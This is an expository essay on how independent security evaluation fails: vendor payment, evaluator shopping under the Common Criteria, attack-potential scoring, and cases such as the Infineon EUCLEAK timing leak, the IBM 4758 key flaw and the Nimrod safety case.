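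The reviewers also differed, because the university's team included academic security researchers who could build on published attacks against earlier voting machines and whose careers benefit from finding flaws. The new payer wasn't neutral either, since Bowen had campaigned on doubts about electronic voting. If payers get the results they want, the review may have leaned toward finding problems. Publishing the reports reduced this concern, because other experts could check the reported flaws.

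The vendors objected to the test conditions. A Sequoia spokeswoman told IT World Canada that the review hadn't used the procedures of a real election, such as the rules about who may touch a machine. Bishop's teams had made no assumptions about such safeguards. Matt Blaze, who led the review of Sequoia's code, wrote in a reply quoted in Schneier's *More on the California Voting Machine Review* that the red teams had succeeded because the machines' built-in security mechanisms "simply don't work properly". Sequoia's objection is relevant to how easily someone could steal an election, but it doesn't explain why laboratories had passed machines with defective mechanisms.

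Poor work may be part of the explanation. In 2006 the federal Election Assistance Commission declined to give interim accreditation to CIBER, a laboratory that had tested many of the country's voting systems, after finding that it couldn't document all the required tests. The decision shows that authorities sometimes carry out threats to exclude a laboratory. It also suggests a cause other than payment, because a laboratory that can't keep track of its tests would do bad work whether a state or a vendor hired it.

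To isolate the effect of payment, someone would have to give similar teams the same assignment and machines, with vendors paying some teams and the state paying others. The California review supports the narrower conclusion that a pass from these laboratories was weak evidence of security. All three systems had passed, yet the reviewers compromised each of them within weeks.

### When the vendor does not pay

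Testing on behalf of the relying party can also fail. American insurers set up Underwriters' Laboratories in 1894 because they were paying for fires. The laboratory later tested locks, and insurers had an interest in preventing burglaries too. But the standards it used specified how long a lock must resist picking and didn't cover "bumping", in which a burglar strikes a specially cut key to jolt the pins out of the way. Many high-security locks turned out to be easy to open this way. Anderson and Fuloria say that vendors had in effect written the standards, choosing threats they could handle.

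The loss of a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, is a more direct example because it involved an independent adviser whom the designer did not pay. In September 2006 the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The government appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, to investigate, and he published the Nimrod Review in 2009.

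Much of the review concerns the aircraft's safety case, which was supposed to identify every serious hazard and show that someone had dealt with it. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team commissioned the safety case, and BAE Systems, the company responsible for the aircraft's design, did most of the work on it. The project team also hired QinetiQ, the defense company whose code analysis of the C-130J appears above, as independent adviser. QinetiQ had its own managers and engineers, and the ministry paid its fee, so it looked independent of BAE by IEEE's three tests.

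BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but at a meeting in 2004 it gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ had not adequately briefed its representative at the meeting, and he didn't ask the questions that would have exposed the gaps. QinetiQ later supported signing off the safety case, although its staff had not read BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had never clarified its role, and judged its approach lax and compliant. He considered the safety case the best opportunity to catch the design flaws that had been in the aircraft for years and led to the fire.

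QinetiQ failed partly because it lacked basic diligence, which no rule about payment can guarantee. But the first premise of the argument against vendor payment also applies here, with the customer in the vendor's place. The project team assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, and it treated the safety case largely as paperwork. An adviser who wanted to please this client had little reason to delay the work. The 1970 task force guarded against a similar problem by keeping the using agency's own people off the team that certified a design.

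One disaster can't establish how often advisers paid by the customer fail, since investigators rarely write long reports about advisers who catch problems. It is still a reason to ask what the payer wants as well as who the payer is, and to check that the evaluator did the work. Common Criteria laboratories have to keep evidence of what they examined for each verdict. A similar requirement would have made it much harder for QinetiQ to endorse reports that nobody there had read.

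## Choosing the most lenient evaluator

A vendor that pays for its own evaluation usually also chooses the evaluator. *Evaluator shopping* means choosing a laboratory, national scheme or test scope because it is likely to be lenient. Vendor payment can tempt a laboratory to lower its standards, but shopping can do harm even if no laboratory does so, as long as some laboratories are stricter than others and vendors know which.

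### What a vendor can choose

The simplest choice is between laboratories in the same country. The German certifier, BSI, names at least six in its *List of CC/ITSEC testing laboratories* (CC is the Common Criteria, and ITSEC the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria). In *Assurance and Sustainability*, Anderson says that vendors under ITSEC looked for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions, charge the least or finish soonest. Ken Hake, a laboratory manager, argues in atsec's *Vendor Viewpoints (from a Lab)* that an evaluation costs less when it takes less work, and takes less work when there is less scrutiny. A low price may also reflect an experienced evaluator who needs fewer hours. But if Hake is even partly right, a vendor that chooses only on price will tend to end up with a lenient laboratory, even without looking for one.

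A vendor can also choose the country. atsec has laboratories approved under the American, German, Swedish and Italian schemes, so a client can switch to a different government certifier without leaving atsec. Vendors can buy advice on the choice from the consultancy Corsec, whose marketing in *Common Criteria Schemes* presents the choice as a matter of time, cost and revenue. It warns that most schemes ask for proof that the vendor has customers in their country, and that Canada asks for a letter from one. This wouldn't be much of an obstacle for a company that sells worldwide.

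Finally, a vendor can keep the weak parts of a product out of the evaluation, either through its own security target or by helping to write a protection profile that omits them. Anderson says vendors write profiles around what they can do easily. They might submit the code that starts a device and leave out most of its operating system.

The IBM 4758 security processor shows how an evaluation with a narrow scope can miss a serious flaw. According to Murdoch and colleagues, its FIPS 140 evaluation covered the hardware and core software, but not the IBM program that banks used to manage their keys. That program was supposed to export a 112-bit key only when encrypted under another 112-bit key, because an attacker can find a 56-bit key by trying every possibility. But an attacker could request two 56-bit keys from the processor, find each by brute force (which took two days in 2001), and join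 them to make a 112-bit key. The processor accepted this as a strong key and exported the others encrypted under it, so the attacker could decrypt them all.

The laboratory may have been right about the hardware, and there is no sign that IBM left the program out because it was weak. The case is therefore evidence about narrow evaluation scopes, not about choosing a lenient evaluator.

Vendors can also rig a profile by adding strict requirements that hinder rivals but do little to protect users. Anderson reports that smartcard makers pushed laboratories to demand that the whole development environment for any cryptographic product be cut off from outside networks. This rule does little to prevent most real attacks on smartcards, which probed the chip or measured its power use, but it seriously burdens rivals that develop their products with cloud services.

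### Why mutual recognition rewards leniency

Suppose one country has a strict scheme and its neighbor has a lenient one. If neither accepts the other's certificates, a vendor that wants to sell in both has to pass both evaluations, and the strict scheme protects buyers in its own country. Under mutual recognition, a certificate from either scheme is valid in both countries. A vendor with a weak product then has no reason to go to the strict scheme, and buyers in the strict country get the neighbor's weaker scrutiny.

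Governments have little incentive to fix this, because a lenient scheme brings work to a country's laboratories while much of the harm from weak certificates falls on buyers abroad. Anderson adds that nobody inside the system can publicly name the lenient countries without causing a diplomatic incident.

Recognition has large benefits too. Cisco's *CC Embrace Reform Extend* puts it first among the advantages of Common Criteria and lists 26 participating countries. Evaluating a router 26 times would be very expensive, and the later evaluations would probably find little that the earlier ones had missed. Recognition also gives countries without their own laboratories some assurance they would otherwise lack.

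Lerner and Tirole's *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2004) provides the standard theory of how sponsors choose certifiers. Roughly, a sponsor wants the friendliest certifier whose approval will still persuade users. Users' skepticism therefore limits how lenient a certifier can be and still attract business. A mutual recognition agreement weakens that limit, because each government that signs it promises to accept the certificates whether or not they are persuasive.

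### How good the evidence is

Anderson makes the most specific claims about national differences. He wrote in 2020 that people generally consider Germany almost impossibly difficult and the Netherlands somewhere in the middle, while Spain and Hungary let laboratories be lenient with sponsors. He also says an evaluation in Germany costs perhaps three times as much as one in Hungary.

These are a well-informed critic's observations, not measurements. Some of the price difference presumably reflects wages. The remark about Hungary is also puzzling, because Common Criteria Portal's *Members of the CCRA* lists Hungary as a country that accepts certificates without issuing them. Unless its status has changed, other members never had to recognize Hungarian certificates under that arrangement, however lenient the evaluations were. The comparison is also dated, since TrustCB describes the Dutch national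 scheme as closed except for maintenance, and the shared European scheme has replaced the other national schemes in the EU.

Official statistics count certificates issued, not failed evaluations, so they can't establish whether applicants choose lenient evaluators. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reported that European laboratories had produced 1,864 certificates by November 2017, about 150 a year. A country might issue many certificates because its scheme is lenient or because it has a large smartcard industry.

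The EU's Cybersecurity Act says its certification framework should be uniform to prevent "certification shopping" between stricter and more lenient member states, as reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 70* (2025). Legislators evidently thought the risk was real, though the recital gives no figures. Gerald Krummeck, who headed atsec's German laboratory, wrote in atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* that some nations had apparently stopped trusting one another's certificates at levels they used to accept. He had a commercial interest in saying so, since a laboratory in a strict country loses business to laboratories in lenient ones.

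Vendors' own accounts suggest that they care a good deal about time and money. In *The Common Criteria*, Jackson (2007) reports that Richard Smith, a computer scientist who formerly worked on evaluations at the security company Secure Computing, sees getting a product evaluated as a business decision, not a technical one. The vendors Hake quotes chose schemes by speed, cost and the assurance level offered, and several wanted faster or cheaper evaluations. None said they wanted lenient evaluations, but a vendor would be unlikely to tell its laboratory that.

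One of Hake's vendors took a harder route because its customers asked for a particular assurance level. The catalogue of certified products has similar evidence on a larger scale. Anderson notes that vendors in France and Germany still offer many smartcards with certificates at high assurance levels. If every vendor went wherever it was easiest to pass, Germany should have lost this business long ago. This fits Lerner and Tirole's theory, since the banks and governments that buy smartcards are harder to persuade than most customers. Anderson gives some of the credit to a committee of European intelligence agencies, which he calls an informal cartel. He says it kept evaluations of such devices honest for a while.

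It is very likely that schemes have differed in strictness and that some vendors took advantage of this. Nobody knows how many weak products got certificates that way.

### Why Britain stopped issuing certificates

Britain gave up its own scheme on 1 October 2019. In *Common Criteria*, NCSC, the part of GCHQ that ran the scheme, cites limited demand from the British market and developers. The agency thought that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to overall security, and that a national scheme was no longer an appropriate use of its resources. According to Anderson, officials had decided by 2017 that the criteria were neither necessary nor sufficient for security.

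Neither account mentions evaluator shopping. It may have contributed to the low demand, because a vendor has little reason to seek a British certificate if a cheaper foreign one is accepted equally, but this is speculation.

Britain still recognizes other countries' certificates. A contact at GCHQ told Anderson that it gives each one "precisely the weight it deserves". GCHQ can judge that weight because it has experts who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one. Most buyers lack such experts and have to take the certificate at face value.

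### Three attempts and one published pass

The invented figures from the start of this account can show how shopping for an evaluator affects the value of a pass. With 100 robust defenses and 900 weak ones, a pass from one outside laboratory that stops 70% of the weak ones raised the probability that a defense was robust from 10% to about 26%.

Now suppose the laboratories keep the same standards, but developers may try up to three, stop at the first pass, and keep any failures secret. If the laboratories' errors are independent, a weak defense fails all three with probability 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or about 34%, so it passes about 66% of the time. Nearly all the robust defenses pass too, but there are so many more weak ones that the reader's belief that a passing defense is robust falls to about 14%, not far above the initial 10%.

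If a public register lists every attempt, the reader can separate the cases:

| What the register shows | Robust defenses | Weak defenses | Chance of being robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at the first laboratory | 95 | 270 | 26% |
| One failure, then a pass | 4.75 | 189 | 2.5% |
| Two failures, then a pass | 0.24 | 132 | 0.2% |
| A pass, with the attempts hidden | 100 | 591 | 14% |

The register restores the lost information. A pass on the first attempt again leaves the reader 26% confident that the defense is robust, while a pass after a failure leaves the reader less confident than before any testing. The developer of a robust defense benefits because, without the register, readers can't distinguish its first-attempt pass from a weak defense's pass on the third try.

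Independent errors make a second opinion valuable when the reader sees every result, but they do harm when the developer can hide failures, because a weak defense that fails at one laboratory may pass at another. If all three laboratories missed exactly the same things, a weak defense that failed at the first would also fail at the others, and the developer would gain nothing by trying again.

Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2008), in *Fear of Rejection?*, study another way the same problem can arise. In their model, equally strict audits give the same result, so sellers gain nothing by trying a second certifier as strict as the first. Instead, some apply to a demanding certifier first and move to an easier one if rejected. The demanding certifier keeps rejections secret because publishing them would drive away sellers, who are its customers.

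Suppose 100 sellers have acceptable products, half of high quality and half of low quality, and a random half of the sellers try the demanding certifier first. It certifies 25 high-quality products and quietly rejects 25 low-quality ones, which then go to the easier certifier. The other 50 sellers go straight there with 25 products of each kind. So the easier certifier approves 25 high-quality products and 50 low-quality ones, and a buyer who sees its certificate should be only 33% confident of high quality instead of 50%. In general, if a share *ρ* of products is of high quality, a share *x* of sellers aims high first, and buyers hear of a rejection anyway with probability *d*, belief after a certificate from the easier certifier with no known rejection is

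(1 − *x*)*ρ* / [1 − *x* + *x*(1 − *ρ*)(1 − *d*)].

When *d* is 1, as it would be with a complete register, this goes back to *ρ*.

Registers of this kind are feasible. Farhi and colleagues note that the companies behind university entrance exams such as the SAT disclose a student's previous attempts, whereas scientific journals usually don't reveal which papers they have rejected. But a register would have to start when the vendor first hires a laboratory. The same paper describes how credit rating agencies sold companies an advance opinion on how they would rate a deal. A company that disliked the opinion could decide not to ask for the rating, and the public never learned of it. A vendor could use an analysis of its product's shortcomings before a Common Criteria evaluation in the same way. Canada lists a product as under evaluation only after its security target has passed, so there is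 no public record of a vendor that gives up before then.

The table is also too harsh on vendors that fix their products between attempts, because it assumes that both laboratories test the same version. A useful register would record what the vendor changed.

A more serious limitation is that a register doesn't show whether the vendor chose a lenient laboratory from the start. Evaluations are slow and expensive, so a sensible vendor will start with the laboratory known to be easy if it can find out which one that is. If that laboratory passes 66% of weak defenses, belief that a defense is strong after it passes is again about 14%, but the register shows only one attempt and no failures.

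### Taking choices away from the vendor

A common protection profile limits a vendor's choice of scope, especially if the scheme insists on *exact conformance*, which means that the security target must contain all the profile's requirements and no others. The vendor then cannot leave out a weak component that the profile covers. The ban on additions presumably keeps laboratories from having to invent tests for claims the profile does not cover, but it can be inconvenient for a vendor that wants to claim more. One of Hake's vendors was getting two certificates from work in one place, because one scheme demanded exact conformance and another allowed the product to exceed the profile.

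*Collaborative protection profiles*, which began to appear in 2015, are meant to give each class of product a single profile. Companies in the industry write the profile together, with input from governments and academics, so that no one company can tailor it to its own product. The profiles also move schemes from general assurance levels toward specific tests, which should leave less room for differences between laboratories.

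Krummeck objected to this before the first of them appeared. He argued that products in the same class differ too much for any list of tests to be detailed enough, and that an evaluation reduced to a checklist "has no value at all". He said he would accept a doctor who used a checklist, but would leave one who could diagnose only the diseases on it. A reader replied that the old process took so long that laboratories were evaluating products no longer on sale, and that the new approach still left vulnerability analysis to the evaluator's judgment. That seems right, since finding new attacks is the part of an evaluation that depends most on skill, but it means a vendor can still benefit from choosing an evaluator who isn't very good at finding them.

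Anderson objects that vendors have completely captured the system outside Europe. American companies certify firewalls and routers against profiles their industry wrote, and Japanese companies certify printers and fax machines. A certified fax machine only has to behave as one would expect a fax machine to, and doesn't have to encrypt anything. He adds that most customers can't tell a certificate under one of these profiles from one under the older, more demanding rules.

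The types of product in a catalogue aren't good evidence that the requirements are weak, and a modest profile for fax machines does no harm if buyers know what it covers. Rival companies that write a profile together also have a reason to stop each other from adding requirements that favour their own products. But they all benefit from lenient requirements, so the outside members have to push for stricter ones. Britain kept contributing to these profiles after it stopped issuing certificates, which suggests that NCSC thought outsiders could still influence them. Even when companies capture a profile, critics can attack one public document instead of hundreds of separate security targets.

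Governments have also reduced what a lenient certificate is worth abroad. Common Criteria has seven *evaluation assurance levels*, from EAL1, which requires only functional testing, to EAL7, which requires a formally verified design. Under the rules in Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products*, members recognize certificates up to EAL4 if they are based on a collaborative profile. Without such a profile, members treat anything from EAL3 upward as EAL2. A lenient country can still issue an EAL4 certificate, but the certificate helps the vendor little in other member countries. The drawback is that a careful German evaluation at EAL4 gets no more credit under these rules than a careless one.

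The EU, by contrast, recognizes high-level certificates across its members and relies on common rules and peer assessment to keep standards equal. Those rules may change again, since *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (European Commission, 2026) proposes to repeal and replace the act they are based on.

Certifiers can also make leniency riskier for laboratories, as the United States does with penalty points. NIST's *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-107-2018* (2018) gives a Common Criteria laboratory one point for poor project management, three for missing documents or a missed schedule, and five for a security-related fault or an inaccurate description of the product. A laboratory that reaches 12 points within its two-year accreditation period faces suspension. The bulletin also requires a supervised commercial evaluation every year instead of every two years. NIST's *Common Criteria Testing LAP* (2013), updated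 in April 2025, still lists both rules, and NIST (2024) sets a similar limit for FIPS 140 laboratories.

This is a more believable threat than revocation, but it has some odd effects. Four missed schedules lead to suspension but two security-related faults don't, which gives an evaluator little reason to spend an extra week on something suspicious. Points also expire at the end of each period, so a laboratory with 11 can start again from zero. Most importantly, a certifier can only give points for problems it notices in the laboratory's evidence.

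The existence of a penalty doesn't show that certifiers use it. Suspensions of American laboratories should be visible, because the accreditor keeps a public directory. But under NIST (2024), a laboratory that lets its accreditation expire has terminated it voluntarily, so a laboratory in trouble might be able to leave without a formal penalty. German licenses expire, so the certifier could quietly refuse to renew them. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's rules allow the certifier to revoke a laboratory's approval if its poor evaluations bring the program into disrepute.

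The most direct remedy for laboratory shopping is to have someone other than the vendor choose the laboratory, as the regulator and researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat. This would stop a vendor from starting with a laboratory it knows to be easy, which a register can't do. The choice couldn't be completely random, because laboratories specialize. Krummeck compares using the wrong one to having a family doctor perform brain surgery. For smartcards, a country may have only a few suitable laboratories, and one of them may belong to the vendor's competitor. The vendor would need some right to refuse, and each refusal would give it back some control over the choice.

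Assigning laboratories within one country also doesn't stop a vendor from taking its product to another. To prevent that, a single body would have to assign laboratories across borders, and governments would have to let it send work to foreign laboratories instead of their own.

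## Flaws that independent laboratories missed

A laboratory that the vendor could not choose, pay or pressure might still pass a weak product. It might not attack hard enough, the weak part might be outside the evaluation, or nobody in the field might know to look for that kind of flaw. Security chips are a good test of how much these problems matter, because laboratories attack them harder than almost any other commercial product and outsiders have still broken some of them.

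### How hard the laboratory attacks

Common Criteria has five levels of *vulnerability analysis*, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. The evaluator looks for possible flaws, judges whether an attacker of a given strength could use them, and then tries the attacks. At the lowest levels, the evaluator searches only public information about known weaknesses. At the higher levels, the evaluator also examines the developer's design documents.

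Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the official manual for evaluators, assigns each level an attacker whom the evaluator is supposed to imitate. For smartcards and similar chips, ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) measures an attack's difficulty in points. The product passes if every workable attack costs at least the minimum for its level:

| Level | Attacker the product must resist | Minimum points |
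|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | 16 |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic | 21 |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | 25 |
| AVA_VAN.5 | High | 31 |

The industry association GlobalPlatform (2026) was still presenting the same ranges in May 2026.

A pass covers only the attacks considered at the chosen evaluation level. FMV, the defense agency that runs Sweden's certification scheme, explains that an AVA_VAN.2 evaluation does not consider attacks that require an attacker rated Moderate or higher. An honest laboratory can therefore pass a product at that level even though a well-equipped attacker could break it.

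ENISA divides an attack into two phases. *Identification* means working out the attack and showing that it succeeds. *Exploitation* means repeating it on another copy of the product by following the first attacker's instructions. The evaluator scores each phase for time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the product and access to samples, then adds the scores together. The evaluator adds more points if the attacker needs special test samples.

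Thiebeauld (2015) gives an example in which an attacker extracts an encryption key from a chip by statistical analysis:

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Under 10 samples: 0 | Under 10 samples: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialized: 3 | Specialized: 4 |
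| Total | 17 | 9 |

The sum is 26, so the chip passes at AVA_VAN.4 and fails at AVA_VAN.5.

Small changes in the evaluator's judgment can reverse that verdict. Six of the points reflect the attacker's need for "critical" information, which the developer restricts to small teams. If public documents were enough, the total would drop to 20 and the chip would also fail at AVA_VAN.3. If repeating the attack took more than a month instead of less than a day, the total would rise to 31 and the chip would pass at the top level.

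The evaluator often estimates the scores for the exploitation phase without carrying it out in full. The developer may challenge the scores before certification, and if the two can't agree, the certifier decides. Independence matters here because a laboratory that wants to keep a client can give way on one or two scores without hiding anything.

Independence has less effect on how long the laboratory spends looking for flaws. ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip at AVA_VAN.5. Laboratories may depart from that if they give the certifier a reason, but ENISA says it is "not reasonable to expect" them to spend extra time on attacks. For each product, the laboratory selects attacks from a shared catalogue with the certifier's agreement. ENISA also encourages laboratories to search for new attacks, but an evaluator with three person-months and a long catalogue probably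 has little time to do so.

### The timing leak in Infineon's chips

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed how to copy a secret key from a YubiKey 5, a small device people use to prove their identity when logging in to websites. The flaw was in the digital signature software supplied by Infineon, which manufactured the device's chip. Roche estimated that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years, during which Infineon's chips and this software went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5.

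To sign a message, the chip picks a new secret number *k* and computes

*s* = *k*<sup>−1</sup>(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*,

where *d* is the long-term private key, *h* is a digest of the message, *r* is the other half of the signature and *N* is a public constant. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange this to get the private key:

*d* = *r*<sup>−1</sup>(*ks* − *h*) mod *N*.

Infineon's software computed the inverse of *k* with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of divisions whose timing depends on the numbers involved. A probe held over the chip can detect that timing in the chip's electromagnetic emissions. To keep the timing from revealing *k*, Infineon first multiplied *k* by a random number, but that number was only 32 bits long, so a computer can try all of the about 4 billion possible values.

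The equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. For the YubiKey itself, Roche used an oscilloscope that added about €30,000, but was confident that the cheaper one would have been enough. The attacker has to get hold of the device, open its plastic case and record signals for a few minutes. The analysis took about 24 hours, and Roche thought more engineering could reduce it to less than an hour. Each website has its own key, so the attacker must repeat the recording for every account. In many cases the attacker also needs the victim's password. Roche advised people to keep using their YubiKeys because they still protect against fake login pages, a far more common threat.

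This attack scores 24 points on ENISA's scale in an unofficial rating. Identification accounts for 15: five for more than a month's work, five for requiring an expert, three for specialized equipment and two for finding a similar card to practice on. Exploitation adds nine if a proficient attacker with the same kind of equipment needs less than a day. A chip vulnerable to a 24-point attack should fail at both AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5.

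But a developer could argue for a higher score. Finding the attack arguably took expertise in two fields, cryptography and the analysis of emissions, which adds two points. Repeating it may need an expert, which adds another two. It may also take longer than a day. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) reports that a team at the security company NCC Group needed two weeks to reproduce Roche's result, which would add three. The total would then be 31, a pass at the top level. A laboratory that found the leak might therefore still have had to argue about whether it counted.

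### Why the laboratories missed it

Lack of time probably doesn't fully explain why the laboratories missed the flaw. Roche's project lasted two years, with long breaks, and he gave it up at one point in 2023, but much of his effort went into working out from the emissions what Infineon's software was doing. The laboratories could read the source code, so an evaluator could have seen in much less time that the calculation took longer for some numbers than for others, and that the random number was short.

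It seems more likely that they saw the algorithm and thought it was safe. As far as Roche knew, nobody had attacked this version of it through its emissions. He quotes a 2020 research paper that described it as "considered safe in this context", and the developers of LibreSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, had chosen it as a protection against timing attacks. An evaluator who shared that belief would have had little reason to spend scarce time testing it. This is a guess, because the laboratories have not explained what they did.

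The 80 evaluations also gave far fewer than 80 independent chances to find the flaw. If each had independently had even a 5% chance of finding it, the chance that all 80 would miss it would have been 0.95<sup>80</sup>, or less than 2%. Either each evaluation had almost no chance of finding the flaw, or the evaluations had a lot in common.

Several signs suggest that they did. Many covered new versions of a chip that already had a certificate. All but two of the certificate numbers in Roche's list are German, and the other two are Dutch. The evaluators may have overlapped as well. Recent certificates from BSI, the German certifier, list TÜV Informationstechnik as the laboratory for one of the chip families on Roche's list (BSI, 2026) and for a different Infineon chip (BSI, 2026). These certificates don't establish who did the earlier work, but a vendor has good reasons to return to a laboratory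 that knows its products.

The rules for products built on certified chips spread such mistakes further. When a company makes a bank card or passport from a certified chip, the laboratory evaluating the product takes the chip's properties from the earlier certification and isn't supposed to repeat that evaluation. This avoids a lot of duplicated work, but it also means that even an independent second laboratory inherits whatever the first one overlooked.

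### What the certifiers did next

Roche told Infineon and the German and French certifiers about the flaw in April 2024, more than four months before he published. By late July, Infineon had a working fix that made the random number as long as *k*. It offered Roche a corrected chip to examine, but he declined because he couldn't check the fix properly without the source code. He left that to the Common Criteria laboratories, the same kind of evaluator that had missed the flaw.

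The fix had not passed a Common Criteria evaluation when NinjaLab, Roche's company, announced the attack. The heise online article *EUCLEAK* reports that BSI later issued three new certificates for Infineon security chips with updated software and was still analyzing other products. BSI also concluded that the German identity card was not vulnerable. According to the article, the affected products met the criteria only with the new software, so BSI evidently did not accept an argument like the one that scores the attack at 31 points.

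New certificates do little for chips already in use, since most of those chips can't receive new software. YubiKeys can't either, so those that Yubico shipped with older firmware remain vulnerable.

An earlier serious flaw in Infineon's certified software became public in 2017, when Matus Nemec and colleagues published ROCA. The attack targeted keys that the software generated for RSA, another method of encryption and signing. The software chose prime numbers with a hidden pattern, which let an attacker calculate a private key from the public one without touching the device. The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. The timing leak remained in the library for another seven years, even though ROCA had given laboratories a reason to examine the rest of the code with particular care.

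The problem is not limited to one manufacturer. In 2021, NinjaLab found a leak in the signature software of NXP chips, which Google used in its login keys. The attack required about ten hours of physical access to the device.

### What the evaluation covers

The laboratories' evaluations covered Infineon's signature software. The FIPS 140 evaluation of the IBM 4758, however, left out the banking program that contained the flaw, so more effort or skill from the laboratory would not have helped.

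The hardware had received its top-level certificate. Murdoch and colleagues write that a physical attacker would have had to get past several layers of tamper-detecting mesh, a solid block of epoxy, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. The attack that joined two weak keys into an apparently strong one bypassed all these defenses.

The attack worked because the program did not tie the two halves of a key together. These halves were different in a strong key and identical in a weak one. The attack let a single employee get at the most important keys, which the program was supposed to prevent.

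An evaluation of the program might have caught the flaw. Under the Common Criteria manual, evaluators are supposed to try commands in an unexpected order and use components in ways the designer did not intend, which is roughly how this attack works. But researchers had only begun to study such attacks around the late 1990s, so an evaluator then might well have passed the program too.

The 1970 Defense Department task force had warned about combining certified and uncertified parts. It doubted that tests could show the boundary between them would hold. It also wanted a second certification at each site that used a system, covering the equipment as installed, the communication lines and the staff's procedures. FIPS 140 and Common Criteria certify only the design. A bank that buys a certified processor still has to find out whether the program running on it is safe and whether its own staff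 use it properly.

A standard can also fail to require useful evidence. In *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, Graydon and Kelly (2013) wrote out the reasoning by which conforming to Common Criteria is supposed to show that a product is secure, and looked for gaps in it. They found 121 problems, ranging from vague wording to missing evidence that would have substantially increased confidence. The count depends on their judgment, and they deliberately left out the separate manual for evaluators, which may resolve some of the vagueness. But an independent evaluator would face the same gaps as one employed by the vendor.

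### Do separate examiners miss the same things?

The best-known test of error independence comes from software engineering. In the 1980s some designers of critical systems hoped to make them very reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote on each answer. In calculating the reliability, they assumed that the versions would fail independently.

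John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in a 1986 experiment. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

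Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, and in two of those cases eight failed together. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 such cases. Programs from different universities also failed together, so working in separate organizations did not prevent shared failures. Some programmers had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

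A second program was still useful. An average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while two programs picked at random both failed on about 13. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on fewer than one. The second program therefore caught about 98% of the first one's failures, but anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the pair's failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

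The experiment used students and a single problem, and writing a program is different from looking for flaws in one. The reason for the result probably applies to laboratories anyway. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained it mathematically a year earlier. Let *m* be the chance that an examiner misses a particular flaw. If some flaws are harder to find than others, *m* varies, and the chance that two examiners both miss a flaw is

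average of *m*<sup>2</sup> = (average of *m*)<sup>2</sup> + variance of *m*.

Because the variance is never negative, two examiners who have never met and who share no employer, client or tools will still tend to miss the same flaws if those flaws are hard for everyone to find.

In the earlier illustration, an outside laboratory passed 95% of 100 robust defenses and 30% of 900 weak ones. The illustration covered only pairs of laboratories whose errors were independent or identical. Suppose instead that a fifth of the weak defenses have an obscure flaw that any laboratory misses 90% of the time, and the rest have an ordinary flaw that any laboratory misses 15% of the time. Each laboratory still passes 30% of the weak defenses overall, but 18% pass both laboratories, twice as many as with independent errors.

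| How the two laboratories' errors relate | Robust defenses passing both | Weak defenses passing both | Chance of being robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90 | 81 | 53% |
| Some flaws are hard for everyone | 90 | 162 | 36% |
| Identical | 95 | 270 | 26% |

In the middle case, a second pass raises the probability from 26% to 36%, much less than a reader who assumed independence would expect. Each further laboratory of the same kind would add less, because most of the remaining weak defenses have obscure flaws.

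A second examiner who uses different methods may therefore be more useful than one who only has different owners. Roche examined Infineon's chips without source code or a catalogue of attacks, and followed up an odd timing pattern for two years. That would be very inefficient as a routine evaluation, but it found a flaw that routine evaluations had missed. Adaptive attacks on machine learning defenses may also be inefficient yet find flaws that routine tests miss.

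### What evaluations do catch

These cases do not show that evaluation is useless. A flaw that a laboratory finds is usually removed before the product is certified, and the public never hears of it. Judging laboratories only by published attacks therefore ignores the flaws they caught.

Roche's work hints at the flaws that evaluation may have helped prevent, which the famous cases leave out. Before he turned to the inversion of *k*, he tried to attack the main calculation in the signature and failed because it was well protected. Infineon's engineers may have protected it on their own initiative, or because they knew a laboratory would attack it.

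FIPS 140 provides some direct evidence. In the early 2000s NIST surveyed its testing laboratories and reported that they had found security flaws in 80 of 164 cryptographic modules and in 88 of 332 algorithm implementations. Vendors had to fix such flaws to get a certificate, so the testing improved a large share of the products.

These figures are old, and they come from laboratories reporting on the value of their own work. The "security flaws" could include departures from the standard that no attacker could have exploited. The survey covers only flaws the laboratories found, so it doesn't show how many they missed.

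Certifiers could estimate the number of missed flaws by occasionally sending the same product to two laboratories without letting them share findings. Suppose one finds ten flaws and the other finds eight, with four in common. The second laboratory found four of the first one's ten, which suggests that it catches about 40% of the product's flaws. If its eight flaws are 40% of the total, the product has about 20. The laboratories found 14 between them, so they missed about six.

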